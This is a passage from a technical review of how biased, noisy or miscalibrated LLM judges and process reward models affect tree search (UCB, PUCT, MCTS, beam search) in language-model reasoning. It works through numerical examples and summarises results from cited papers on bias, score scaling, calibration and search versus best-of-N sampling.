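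A bias shared by all siblings does not change the choice under the plain UCB rule, because adding 0.20 to every average raises every total by 0.20. It can change the choice under PUCT if the program gives unvisited children a value of zero, because the bias then raises only the children already visited. For example, at c = 1, an unvisited step with a prior of 0.01 and a sibling averaging 0.70 would first be tried after about 5,000 parent visits. If the judge inflated the sibling's average to 0.90, it would take about 8,300. MCTSr compares answers from all over the tree, so a bias cancels there only if it is the same for every answer, not just among siblings.

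### A worked example

Let branch A have a true value of 0.60 and branch B one of 0.50. The judge scores A correctly on average and overrates B by 0.20, so their mean scores are 0.60 and 0.70. With C = 1, UCB compares

0.60 + √(ln N / n_A) with 0.70 + √(ln N / n_B).

The search always visits the branch with the larger total, which keeps the two totals close together. Ignoring noise, we can therefore estimate how the visits divide by setting the totals equal, with n_A + n_B = N. At N = 32, A gets about 13 visits and B about 19, and both totals are close to 1.12.

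| Total visits | Visits to A, the better branch | A's share | Regret with this judge | Regret with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 40% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 35 | 35% | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 187 | 19% | 81 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 535 | 5% | 947 | 54 |

At 32 visits, the biased judge does only a little more damage than an unbiased one. The bonuses, at about 0.4 and 0.5, are several times larger than the gap between the scores, so the visits still spread fairly evenly. By 10,000 visits the bonuses have shrunk to 0.13 for A and 0.03 for B, and the choice depends almost entirely on the scores. More search therefore sends a larger share of the visits to the branch the judge wrongly prefers.

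The shrinking bonus would correctly account for the noise if every visit brought a fresh judgment, but not for the bias b. If b is known to be at most L in either direction, a branch's average plus the bonus plus L is a valid upper bound on its true value. Adding L to the formula does not change which branch is chosen, however, because every branch gains the same amount. Only an allowance that differs between nodes could change the choice.

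The exploration constant affects how long the search keeps visiting the better branch. With C = 0.1, A gets about 2 of the first 32 visits instead of 13. If the search returns the branch with the highest average or the most visits, it returns B at every budget in the table. If a program can check complete answers, the visits to A may still help. Suppose that on a harder problem A's completions are right 10% of the time and B's never are, while the judge again scores B higher by 0.10. Thirteen completions of A contain at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but two completions do so only 19% of the time. When answers can be checked, a larger exploration bonus therefore partly protects a short search against the judge's bias.

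### What observing some true rewards would change

Bandit research has studied biased substitute rewards, mostly in settings where the real reward is also observed. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, consider an online service that can predict users' reactions with a model. They point out that choosing options by predicted rewards alone is ineffective unless the average predictions rank the options in their true order, a condition they consider unrealistic in most applications.

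Their algorithm gets round the problem by using predictions only to reduce noise. On each play it observes both the true reward and the prediction, and it also has a pool of predictions made beforehand. Its estimate for an option is

average true reward − λ × (average prediction on these plays − average prediction in the pool),

where λ depends on how closely predictions and rewards move together. If the model overrates an option by 0.20, both prediction averages contain the extra 0.20 and it drops out. For normally distributed rewards, Ji and colleagues prove that the predictions can lower regret and never worsen the guarantee, however large their bias.

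*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) explains why this works. Logarithmic regret follows from confidence intervals that hold around the true mean, and the correction restores such intervals. Without it, bias adds a separate term to the regret. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), which covers choosing a language model for each query, includes a bias term in its regret bound and keeps a running estimate of the bias for each option. A reasoning search that relies only on a judge has no true rewards, so it can't make either correction.

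### When deeper scores correct a parent, and when they repeat its error

Most visits to a branch add the score of a node further down the tree. If those scores are more accurate than the branch's own, they can correct the branch's estimated value. A final answer's score has no bias if it comes from a sound program check, and many flaws are easier to see in a finished solution than in its first line. Unrelated errors also tend to cancel in an average.

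However, descendants contain the text of their ancestors, so the judge often misses the same errors in both. Suppose the model writes the identity on the sum-of-squares problem as x² + y² = (x + y)² − xy, omitting the factor of 2, and the judge misses the error. The next steps, 100 − 21 = 79, are correct arithmetic, so each one earns a high score and raises the average of the flawed opening.

How much averaging helps depends on how closely the errors are related. If each descendant's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of m of them has a standard deviation of

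σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If the error in each judgment has a standard deviation of σ = 0.20, averaging the judgments of 25 descendants reduces it to 0.04 when the errors are uncorrelated. When each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.144, and adding more descendants can't bring it below 0.141.

The theorem of Shah and colleagues shows that at most a fraction γ^H of the bottom-level error can reach the root, where H is the depth of the tree and γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 by which each step reduces the weight of later rewards. At a depth of 10, the bound is about 35% of the error when γ is 0.9 and about 90% when γ is 0.99. The error shrinks because the true rewards that the search collects on the way down make up the rest of the value. A search for a correct final answer usually has no such rewards and little reason to discount, and as γ approaches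 1, the bound rises to the whole error.

A backup rule that keeps the highest value found, as RAP's does, favours descendants that the judge has overrated. If four nodes all have a true value of 0.50 and independent persistent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score averages 0.60. With ten nodes, it averages 0.65. A branch's estimated value can therefore rise merely because the search has examined more of its nodes.

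Averaging avoids that inflation, but even with accurate scores it undervalues a branch with one excellent continuation and many poor ones until the search concentrates on the excellent one. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used UCT to search for the highest point of a function by repeatedly halving an interval, with unbiased random rewards. The left half of the function reached 1 but oscillated wildly, while the smoother right half never rose above 0.85. UCT searched mostly the right half and moved to the left too late to explore it properly. After 50,000 iterations, the points it chose had an average height of 0.67, which was below even the right half's maximum.

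Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found cases where more search made UCT's decisions worse. They generated two-player games in which a "critical rate" sets how often a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. At a critical rate of 1, where a single mistake loses a won game, accuracy fell as the search grew from 10 to 100,000 iterations, regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves or how they built the evaluation. At 0.5, the effect almost vanished.

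Their theorem covers the critical rate of 1 and holds even when every node's score is exactly right. Far enough down, good and bad branches contain nearly the same proportion of winning positions, so a search that spreads its visits evenly gets nearly equal averages for both. The theorem requires a very large exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 nodes, although the experiments showed the effect at much lower values. The result may not carry over directly to a language model solving a problem, because no opponent makes every other move. It does show that collecting more scores from deeper nodes is not enough by itself to fix the choice of branches, even with a perfect judge.

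### Noise and bias in controlled trees

James and colleagues also tested noise on its own. They built a tree of height 10 with three moves at each node, made the left move always the best and gave UCT 5,000 iterations per move. Instead of playing to the end, the program drew each evaluation from a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation between 0 and 1. When the distribution is wide, single evaluations often put two positions in the wrong order. For positions worth 1 and 0.5, the order is correct 76% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.5, and 64% of the time at 1. Over 2,000 runs, they measured how often UCT picked the right move and how often it ranked all the root's moves correctly. They concluded that accurate values matter less to UCT than evaluations that rank the actions correctly. These were favourable conditions, because every iteration drew a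 new evaluation and errors could average out on the way up the tree. If a judge stores a biased score for each node, the errors don't average out in this way.

In a second experiment, James and colleagues added bias. Each tree had five moves per node and a depth of 5, and the middle move was always the best. The search ran only 30 iterations per move, close to the budget of many language-model searches. To evaluate a node, the program played on to the end, drawing each move from a normal distribution. They varied the distribution's centre, which set the move it favoured, and its width, which set how strongly it favoured that move. They tried each combination on 10,000 trees.

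Narrow distributions centred on the best move gave the best results, clearly better than random play. Very wide distributions did about as well as random play. Narrow distributions centred on a wrong move gave the worst results, below random play. An evaluator that strongly favours a wrong move can therefore be worse than one with no knowledge, because random play samples every part of the branch.

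The rewards at the ends of these games were genuine. The bias came only from which endings the program reached, much as a scorer's labels depend on the generator that completed the solutions. The same wrong preference held at every node, which is a more severe bias than most real judges have, though James and colleagues mention seeing a similar pattern in more realistic domains. In a tree of depth 10, an evaluator that chose the best move 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time beat random play at every budget up to 50,000 simulations, and they don't conclude that knowledge is harmful in general.

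### How large must a gap be before a branch is safe to drop?

UCB gradually visits low-scoring branches less often, but many systems save computation by removing them permanently. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is safe, assuming the judge's bias is at most L in either direction. Its rule gives each branch an interval that extends above and below its average score by a margin for noise plus L for bias. The rule removes a branch only if the top of its interval is below the bottom of another branch's interval.

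Once repeated judging has made the noise margin negligible, the intervals separate when the averages differ by more than 2L. But bias can lower the better branch's average by L and raise the worse one's by L, making the gap between the averages 2L smaller than the true gap. The search is therefore guaranteed to be able to remove the worse branch eventually only when the true gap exceeds 4L.

With L = 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, two branches and 95% confidence, the formula of Qian and colleagues gives about 115 judgments of each branch for a true gap of 0.60, and about 2,600 for a gap of 0.45. For a gap of 0.40 or less, no number of judgments guarantees that the intervals will separate. In the worked example above, the judge overrated B by 0.20, so L is at least 0.20, and the true gap would have to exceed 0.80 for that guarantee.

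When the gap between two branches' true values is small, no method may be able to identify the better branch. With L = 0.1, suppose the branches have true values of 0.60 and 0.40, and the judge underrates the first by 0.10 and overrates the second by 0.10. Both then average 0.50. If the true values and biases are swapped, both still average 0.50. The scores are the same in both cases but the better branch is different, so further judging can't identify it. Qian and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the gap is 2L or less. For gaps between 2L and 4L, their results neither guarantee that a branch can be removed safely nor rule it out.

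These are worst cases. If the judge overrates all the siblings by a similar amount, the shared part cancels and only the differences count towards L, which may then be quite small. Qian and colleagues show that a search which takes the branch with the highest average loses at most 2L in true value, plus an allowance for noise. However, nobody knows L for a real judge, and their pruning method instead sets its threshold from earlier searches.

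### Sixteen judgments and no better ranking

Qian and colleagues also measured how much repeated judging helps an actual language model. They generated 24 maps of 50 random cities and calculated the shortest round trip for each, so they knew the right next city at every point. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, served as the judge and scored eight candidate cities up to 16 times each. The test covered 96 ordinary decision points and 87 "conflict" points, where the right city was not the nearest one.

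| | Ordinary, 1 judgment | Ordinary, 16 judgments | Conflict, 1 judgment | Conflict, 16 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank of the right city (1 is best) | 4.64 | 4.58 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| Mean score gap to the top candidate | 16.7 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| Right city lost when keeping the top 4 | 54.2% | 52.1% | 57.5% | 64.4% |
| Right city lost when keeping the top 6 | 27.1% | 24.0% | 43.7% | 39.1% |

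Repeating the judgments reduced the noise. With a single judgment, the top candidate often ranks first because of a lucky score. Averaging removes much of that luck, which is why the score gap between the top candidate and the right city narrowed by about 40%. But the ranking hardly changed. At the conflict points, the right city had a mean rank of 5.11 after one judgment and after sixteen, so anyone looking only at the score gap would have wrongly concluded that the judge was improving.

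Ranking eight candidates at random would give a mean rank of 4.5, so this judge did little better than chance at ordinary points and worse at conflict points. Errors also added up along a route. With 16 judgments and six of the eight candidates kept, the right city survived at every ordinary point tested on 8 of the 24 maps, about what random choice would achieve, and at every conflict point on only one map.

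This test is hard for a language model, which has to judge distances from text, and a judge that knows its subject should do much better than chance. The ranking is also a strict measure, since a city off the shortest route may lead to a trip that is only slightly longer. The mean rank of 5.11 therefore doesn't measure how much longer the judge's mistakes would make the trip. In this case, though, using sixteen judgments per candidate instead of one made the score steadier without improving the choice.

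## What happens when the scores are on the wrong scale?

An upper-confidence search can go wrong even when the judge ranks every branch correctly. Suppose two openings have true values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the judge scores them 0.82 and 0.88. The order is right, but the gap is a tenth of its true size. If the judge instead scored them 0.6 and 0.4, it would rank them in the wrong order, which is a separate problem and much harder to fix.

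Wrongly spaced scores don't affect a method that only ranks them. Greedy search prefers 0.88 to 0.82 just as it prefers 0.8 to 0.2. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Know What You Don't Know* about best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. Neither method's choices change if the scores change but their order stays the same. UCB, however, adds a bonus to each score, so the size of the gaps matters.

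### Rescaling the scores is the same as changing C

If the judge reports aV + b instead of the true value V, with a above zero, UCB compares

aV + b + C·√(ln N / n).

Subtracting b from every total and dividing by a doesn't change which total is largest. The search therefore makes the same choices as one that compares

V + (C/a)·√(ln N / n).

The shift b doesn't affect which node the search picks, and multiplying all the scores by a has the same effect as dividing C by a. In the example, the judge reports 0.8 + 0.1V, so a search with C = 1 behaves like one with accurate scores and C = 10. The table shows how 20 visits divide between the two openings at C = 1, ignoring noise.

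| Judge | Score of the worse opening | Score of the better opening | Visits | Same as accurate scores with C of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20 | 0.80 | about 3 and 17 | 1 |
| Compressed | 0.82 | 0.88 | about 9 and 11 | 10 |
| Ten-point scale | 2 | 8 | 1 and 19 | 0.1 |

With compressed scores, the search spreads its visits almost evenly. On the ten-point scale, it tries the worse opening once and would not return to it until about 4 × 10¹⁵ visits. That does no harm here, but the search would abandon a good opening for just as long if that opening's first score happened to be six points below another opening's steady average.

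*Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn, 2025) traces the problem to Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Keeping the proof's guarantee for rewards in another range requires multiplying C by the width of that range. A developer who switches to a judge with a different score range therefore has to tune C again, even if both judges rank branches identically.

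A curved scale is harder to correct because no single C suits all of it. Suppose the judge's score is V², where V is the true value. A small difference in V becomes 1.8 times as large in the score near V = 0.9, but only 0.2 times as large near V = 0.1. With C = 1, the search behaves as if C were 0.56 when it compares strong branches and 5 when it compares weak ones.

Averaging can also misrank branches when the judge's scores are a curved function of the true values. Suppose branch A leads to two endings with true values of 0.5 each, and branch B leads to endings with true values of 0.1 and 0.8. A's average is 0.50 and B's is 0.45. If the judge's score is the square of the true value, the average scores are 0.25 for A and about 0.33 for B, so B ranks first even though the judge ordered the individual endings correctly. A backup rule that keeps the highest score avoids this problem, because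 the ending with the highest true value still has the highest score.

### Saturated, coarse and unbounded scores

Scores saturate when they cluster at the top of the scale. If two branches with true values of 0.60 and 0.90 receive scores of 0.985 and 0.995, a search with C = 1 divides 50 visits almost equally between them.

An experiment by Park and colleagues shows how far this can go. They used a process reward model's score for a problem to decide how many solutions to sample. If each solution is correct with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution is

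ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

One sample is enough only if p is at least 0.99. With the raw scores, the rule gave an average of 1.04 samples per problem on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, so at least 96% of the problems scored 0.99 or more. But the weakest generator, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 23% of the set on a single attempt. On the harder AIME competition problems the average was 1.25 samples, so at least three-quarters of the problems scored 0.99 or more, while the best generator solved 14%. The model scored the problems before the generator had written any steps, which is not its usual task, and its scores for partial solutions may be less extreme.

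Coarse scales produce ties. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, true values of 0.66 and 0.74 both become 7, and UCB then chooses between the branches by their visit counts alone. If a judge mostly uses 7, 8 and 9, four siblings will usually include a tie. Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, use ties to limit the size of the tree. Their system writes plans for turning a verbal problem into a program, and a model scores each plan step from 0 to 10. When a new step gets the same score as an existing sibling, the system reuses the sibling. This saves computation, but two different ideas can share a score, and the search then loses one of them.

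Log-probabilities have the opposite problem, because they have no lower limit. In the earlier example, a 10-token step scores −2.2 and a 30-token step scores −6.7. With C = 1, a search that has tried both once would make about 450 million visits before trying the longer step again. For the search to return to it within 20 visits, C would have to be about 3.3. No fixed C restores the original guarantee, since the range of possible scores is infinite.

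Sibling nodes can also be scored on different scales. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) points out that UCB1 assumes all siblings' rewards fall within one known range, and finds that earlier planning programs violated this assumption by using rough estimates of a position's worth as rewards. A language-model search can have the same problem if one model scores unfinished solutions and another scores finished ones, as in TS-LLM. If the second model gives higher scores for the same quality, finished solutions will look better merely because they are finished, and changing C won't fix this.

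### The starting value of an unjudged branch

Unlike plain UCT, PUCT can compare unvisited children with visited ones, so the program has to give each unvisited child a provisional value. Zero is a natural choice in games scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win, because it is the midpoint. But zero is the worst possible score on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best possible score when the values are log-probabilities.

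Suppose an unvisited step has a prior of 0.05 and a starting value of 0, its only sibling has an average of 0.8, and c = 1. The step's total is 0.05·√N, which doesn't reach 0.8 until the parent has 256 visits. The sibling's own small bonus raises this threshold to about 290 visits if its prior is 0.95.

A common alternative is to start an unvisited child at its parent's average. In *Generation and Evaluation of Exploration Terms for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave describes this as the standard convention. In the example, the step then starts at 0.8, and the search tries it after about 19 visits. The number of visits doesn't depend on c, because the two values cancel and c multiplies both bonuses. It doesn't depend on the judge's scale either, because the starting value moves with the scores.

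Starting values matter most at nodes with few visits, which make up much of any search tree. In Go searches of 256 iterations, Cazenave found that 49% of all node visits were to nodes with a visit count of four or less.

A better starting value gets a step its first visit, but later visits depend on the judge's score. In many systems the same model supplies both the prior and the score, so a correct but unusual step that gets a low prior may well also get a low score. Suppose such a step scores 0.3 and its sibling scores 0.8. With priors of 0.05 and 0.95, the step gets its second visit after about 470 visits to the parent, compared with 8 if the priors were equal. The bonus is supposed to give underrated branches like this one another chance, but the low prior removes most of it.

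### Blocksworld and the default constant

In *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few direct tests of these effects in a language-model search. They built a system called SC-MCTS* for Blocksworld, the block-stacking task that RAP had also used. They criticised earlier systems, including RAP, for often keeping a default C of 1 without testing whether it suited their rewards.

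To isolate the effect of C, they used log-likelihood as the only reward and varied C. They found that RAP's value was too small to work well. In their example trees, the search with RAP's value kept following paths it had already explored, while the search that gave the bonus more influence tried new nodes. They warn that the best value may change with a new dataset.

The full system combines three rewards. The first measures how much the main model's predictions for a step differ from those of a much smaller model, the second is log-likelihood, and the third is a self-evaluation. Adding such rewards without rescaling them gives the most influence to the one with the widest spread. If log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 3 and a self-evaluation one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, log-likelihood accounts for 99.9% of the variance in their sum. With several rewards, a wrong scale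 changes the ranking of the nodes as well as the gaps between their scores.

Gao and colleagues dealt with this by collecting sample solutions in advance and measuring how each reward was distributed. Where a reward's values fell into separate clusters, they normalised each cluster on its own:

normalised score = (score − cluster mean) / cluster standard deviation.

They then took a weighted sum of the normalised rewards, and kept updating the means and standard deviations during the search. The formula can reverse the order of scores from different clusters. For example, if one cluster centres on −20 and another on −5, both with a standard deviation of 2, a score of −18 in the first becomes +1 and a score of −7 in the second becomes −1.

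Accuracy still rose. The table shows the results of adding one component at a time, using Llama-3.1-70B on problems that need six moves, with randomly drawn example plans.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search with pseudo-random rewards | 55.92% |
| With the model-difference reward | 62.50% |
| With log-likelihood added | 67.76% |
| With self-evaluation added | 70.39% |
| With normalised rewards | 73.68% |
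| With C retuned | 78.95% |
| With a new backup rule | 80.92% |

Retuning C raised accuracy by 5.27 percentage points, as much as adding log-likelihood and twice as much as adding self-evaluation. There were 152 problems, so normalisation solved five more and the new C another eight. Gains this small could be due to chance, and the gain from each component might have been different if they had been added in another order. Without search, the same model solved 34.21% by reasoning step by step from four examples, so more than 20 points of the improvement came with rewards that carried no information.

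### How much exploration other systems use

A default bonus can also be too large. *MASTER* (2025) describes a search in which a language model assigns the rewards. With a fixed exploration weight, the search scored 0.700, 0.677 and 0.910 on three datasets. Without the bonus, choosing only by the model's initial score, it scored 0.723, 0.703 and 0.910. The paper concludes that the bonus dominated the choice and should depend on the model's confidence.

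Published values of C are hard to compare because the score ranges and formulas differ. The table therefore shows the bonus each value gives a child with one visit when its parent has had 20, as a share of the score range. For formulas that include a prior, the table uses a prior of one third.

| Rule or system | Score range | C | Bonus as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0 to 1 | √2 | 245% |
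| SRA-MCTS (programming plans) | 10 points | 0.5 | 12% |
| EXPLORE (circuit design) | 0 to 1 | 0.5, 1 and 4 | 29%, 58% and 231% |
| Cazenave's Go program | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 15% |
| PUCT for mathematics, as listed by Wei and colleagues | taken as 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 75% to 298% |

These bonuses differ by a factor of more than 20. In SRA-MCTS, Xu and colleagues limit the search to five iterations. At that point, a step selected once has a bonus of 0.90 points, too small to lift it above a sibling whose current score is one point higher.

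*EXPLORE* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the only language-model system in the table with a published sweep over several values of C. It searches for power-converter circuits, using a language model for the priors and a circuit simulator for the rewards. C = 1 improved faster in the first few iterations, but C = 4 had the highest success rate after 100 generations. C = 4 was the largest value tested, so the best value may be higher. The simulator's rewards don't share the language model's mistakes, so a search that relies on a model's scores might need a different constant.

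Some programs calculate C from the scores instead. MuZero uses the difference between the highest and lowest values in the tree, which a single extreme score can distort. If nine answers score between 70 and 90 and a tenth scores −100, a gap of 20 points becomes only about a tenth of the range. Schmöcker and colleagues recommend twice the standard deviation of all the values in the tree. This beat any single fixed constant and earlier methods of adapting it in tests on a wide range of planning problems and two-player games, with at least 2,000 runs per result. The tests did not include language-model judges. The method sets C to 0.6 for the two openings with true values of 0.2 and 0.8, and to 0.06 for the compressed scores. The visits divide at about 2 and 18 in both cases.

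### How miscalibrated are process reward models?

A calibrated judge's scores match observed success rates, so nodes scored 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. This groups the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of scores in the bin. An error of 0.30 means that scores differ from success rates by 30 percentage points on average.

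Park and colleagues measured this error for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, then one of the best small open scorers, on solutions from six generators, using sampled completions to estimate true success rates. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) later tested the same scorer with another recalibration method in *Distributional Process Reward Models*. The table shows three of the six generators.

| Generator and problems | Park, raw | Park, recalibrated | Ma, raw | Ma, recalibrated |
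|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.24 | under 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The two papers report considerably different error sizes, even for the same model's raw scores. In both, the scores are mostly too high, and the errors are larger on AIME for every generator shown except the weakest one in Park's measurements. A value of C tuned on one set of problems may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same judge.

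A judge can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell good branches from bad ones. Park and colleagues note that a scorer that returns the average success rate for every input has an error of zero. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so a scorer that always answered 0 would have about the same calibration error as the recalibrated one in the table, but would be useless for choosing a branch.

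### When recalibration helps the search

The simplest recalibration methods pass every score through one rising curve. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps. Neither can reverse the order of two scores or separate tied ones, so neither can repair misranking. If the distortion is linear, tuning the exploration constant C works equally well. Recalibration works better when the distortion is curved, because it can restore the right spacing throughout the scale and keep averaging from changing the order of nodes. It can also put two scorers on a common scale, provided each has its own curve.

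Recalibration can even reduce the damage from misranking. Suppose a judge scores every branch either 0.9 or 0.3, but branches scored 0.9 succeed 55% of the time and those scored 0.3 succeed 45% of the time. Recalibration replaces the scores with 0.55 and 0.45, and this smaller gap reflects how weakly the scores predict success. When the judge ranks two siblings in the wrong order, a search with C = 1 gives the better one about 3 of 20 visits with the raw scores and about 8 with the recalibrated ones.

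Setting C from the spread of the scores would undo this benefit. With only these two branches in the tree, twice the standard deviation is 0.1, and the better branch gets about 2 visits. Normalisation treats a small gap between scores as an effect of the scale, but the gap may be small because the judge is weak. Normalisation is safest when the scores are known to rank branches well, and riskiest when persistent bias causes most of the differences between siblings' scores.

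A single correction curve also has to suit the problems it is applied to. The simple methods that Park and colleagues fitted on MATH problems typically calibrated poorly on AIME. Their own method retrains the scorer's last layer, so the correction depends on the problem and the solution so far. Ma and colleagues' method also uses the scorer's internal representation. Two nodes with the same raw score can then receive different corrected scores, so these methods could, in principle, fix some ranking errors.

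Neither paper's main experiments test that possibility. Both use the recalibrated scores to decide how many solutions to sample and the raw scores to pick the final answer. Recalibration clearly helps with the first task. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B reached 64.4% accuracy with 64 samples per problem. Using the raw scores to set the number of samples cut accuracy to 46.7%, while using the recalibrated scores kept it at 62.2% with 36% of the samples. But Ma and colleagues caution that their method depends on how well the original scorer ranks solutions and can't recover meaningful estimates from an unreliable one. With ReasonEval-7B as the scorer and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, their method raised the scores' mean squared error on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

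## How good must the judge be before search beats simple sampling?

Best-of-N sampling uses the judge's scores only once, to pick one of the N complete answers. If a program can check the answers, sampling doesn't need a judge. A tree search relies on the scores at every branch, so a poor judge has many more chances to misdirect the search.

### The 90% figure

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) separated the generator, the judge and the planning method so they could vary one at a time. The generator was always CodeLlama-13B. It wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and short Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. The simplest planning method was re-ranking, another name for best-of-N. The others were iterative correction, which rewrites the best answer for up to ten rounds,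 and a tree search that extends a program by one clause or line at a time.

Chen and colleagues controlled the judge's accuracy by simulating a judge from the known answers. It returned the true score s with probability τ, and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply and overtook them at 0.9. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

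The sharp rise is probably due partly to the design of the search, which has no exploration bonus, always extends the highest-scoring partial program, and scores each step by its best completion. If five completions of a step are all wrong, at least one will look correct 67% of the time when the judge reverses one score in five, and 41% of the time when it reverses one in ten. One such error can misdirect the search. UCT averages its results and is less sensitive to a single false success, so the 90% figure may not apply to it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists a judge accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

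A real judge near the threshold also gave tree search no clear advantage over re-ranking. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was shown the result of running each query, it scored the correct query above a wrong one 90.0% of the time on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. With this judge, tree search answered 66.0% of the Spider questions and re-ranking answered 67.0%. On Bird, tree search answered 22.7% and re-ranking 22.3%. Accuracy of about 90% may not have been enough here because a real judge's errors persist and tend to affect similar programs together, whereas the simulated judge's errors were random.

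GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% on GSM8K, but because of its cost Chen and colleagues did not run the searches with it. Even with a perfect simulated judge, tree search beat re-ranking by only 5.2 percentage points on Spider and 2.3 on Bird, and the Bird difference was not statistically significant.

### Ahead at one sample, behind at 32

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step-level beam search with independent sampling as the number of samples grows. The search keeps b partial solutions, generates eight continuations of each, and has a judge choose the best b, repeating until it has b complete solutions. They compared its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, with that of b independent samples.

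The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The two judges were a value model trained on the generator's own solutions and a PRM trained on a public set of step labels, which Yu and colleagues found noisy and incomplete.

With one sample, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with either generator, but it was behind at 16 samples and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-model search at four samples. The table shows the percentage-point difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left the tested level out of the training data.

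| Problems | Value model, 1 sample | Value model, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
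| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The loss at 32 samples grows with each level when the value model is the judge, but peaks at level 4 with the PRM. Both judges did worse on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones of the same level.

In this comparison, a beam search that finishes 32 solutions generates 256 continuations at each step, so it produces roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent samples. If both methods produced the same amount of text, search's losses would probably be larger and its lead at one sample smaller.

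Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in the problems left unsolved by value-model searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They sampled 4 completions of each candidate for GSM8K and 16 for MATH, and called a candidate valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator produced valid candidates at some step but the judge kept none of them. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a valid candidate at some step.

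The definition of "valid" is lenient. A partial solution with a true value of 0.05 has a 56% chance of producing a correct answer in 16 tries, yet dropping it for a better one would not be a mistake. Some of these selection failures may therefore have been reasonable choices that turned out badly. But when Yu and colleagues kept the beam at eight and generated more candidates for the judges to choose from, coverage stayed flat or fell, even though valid candidates became available on more problems.

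Relying less on the judge's ranking helped. Yu and colleagues replaced the strict cut with a random draw that favoured high scores. At one setting, this raised the share of selection steps that kept a valid candidate by 5.4 points on MATH and 11.8 points on unfamiliar level 4 problems. Completing each candidate once and having the same judge assess the finished solution also helped, by 1.7 and 6.0 points respectively.

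### The accuracy needed rises with the number of samples

A small example shows why an early lead can turn into a loss. Suppose a problem has two possible first steps, and the generator writes each half the time. Completions of the first step are right 20% of the time and completions of the second never are. A judge picks the better step with probability q, and the search then spends all N completions on that step. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the search succeeds with probability

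q × (1 − 0.8^N).

Without a judge, half of the completions go to each step, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.8^(N/2). (A single completion starts from either step at random and succeeds 10% of the time.)

| Completions | Success without a judge | Success if the judge is right | Judge accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
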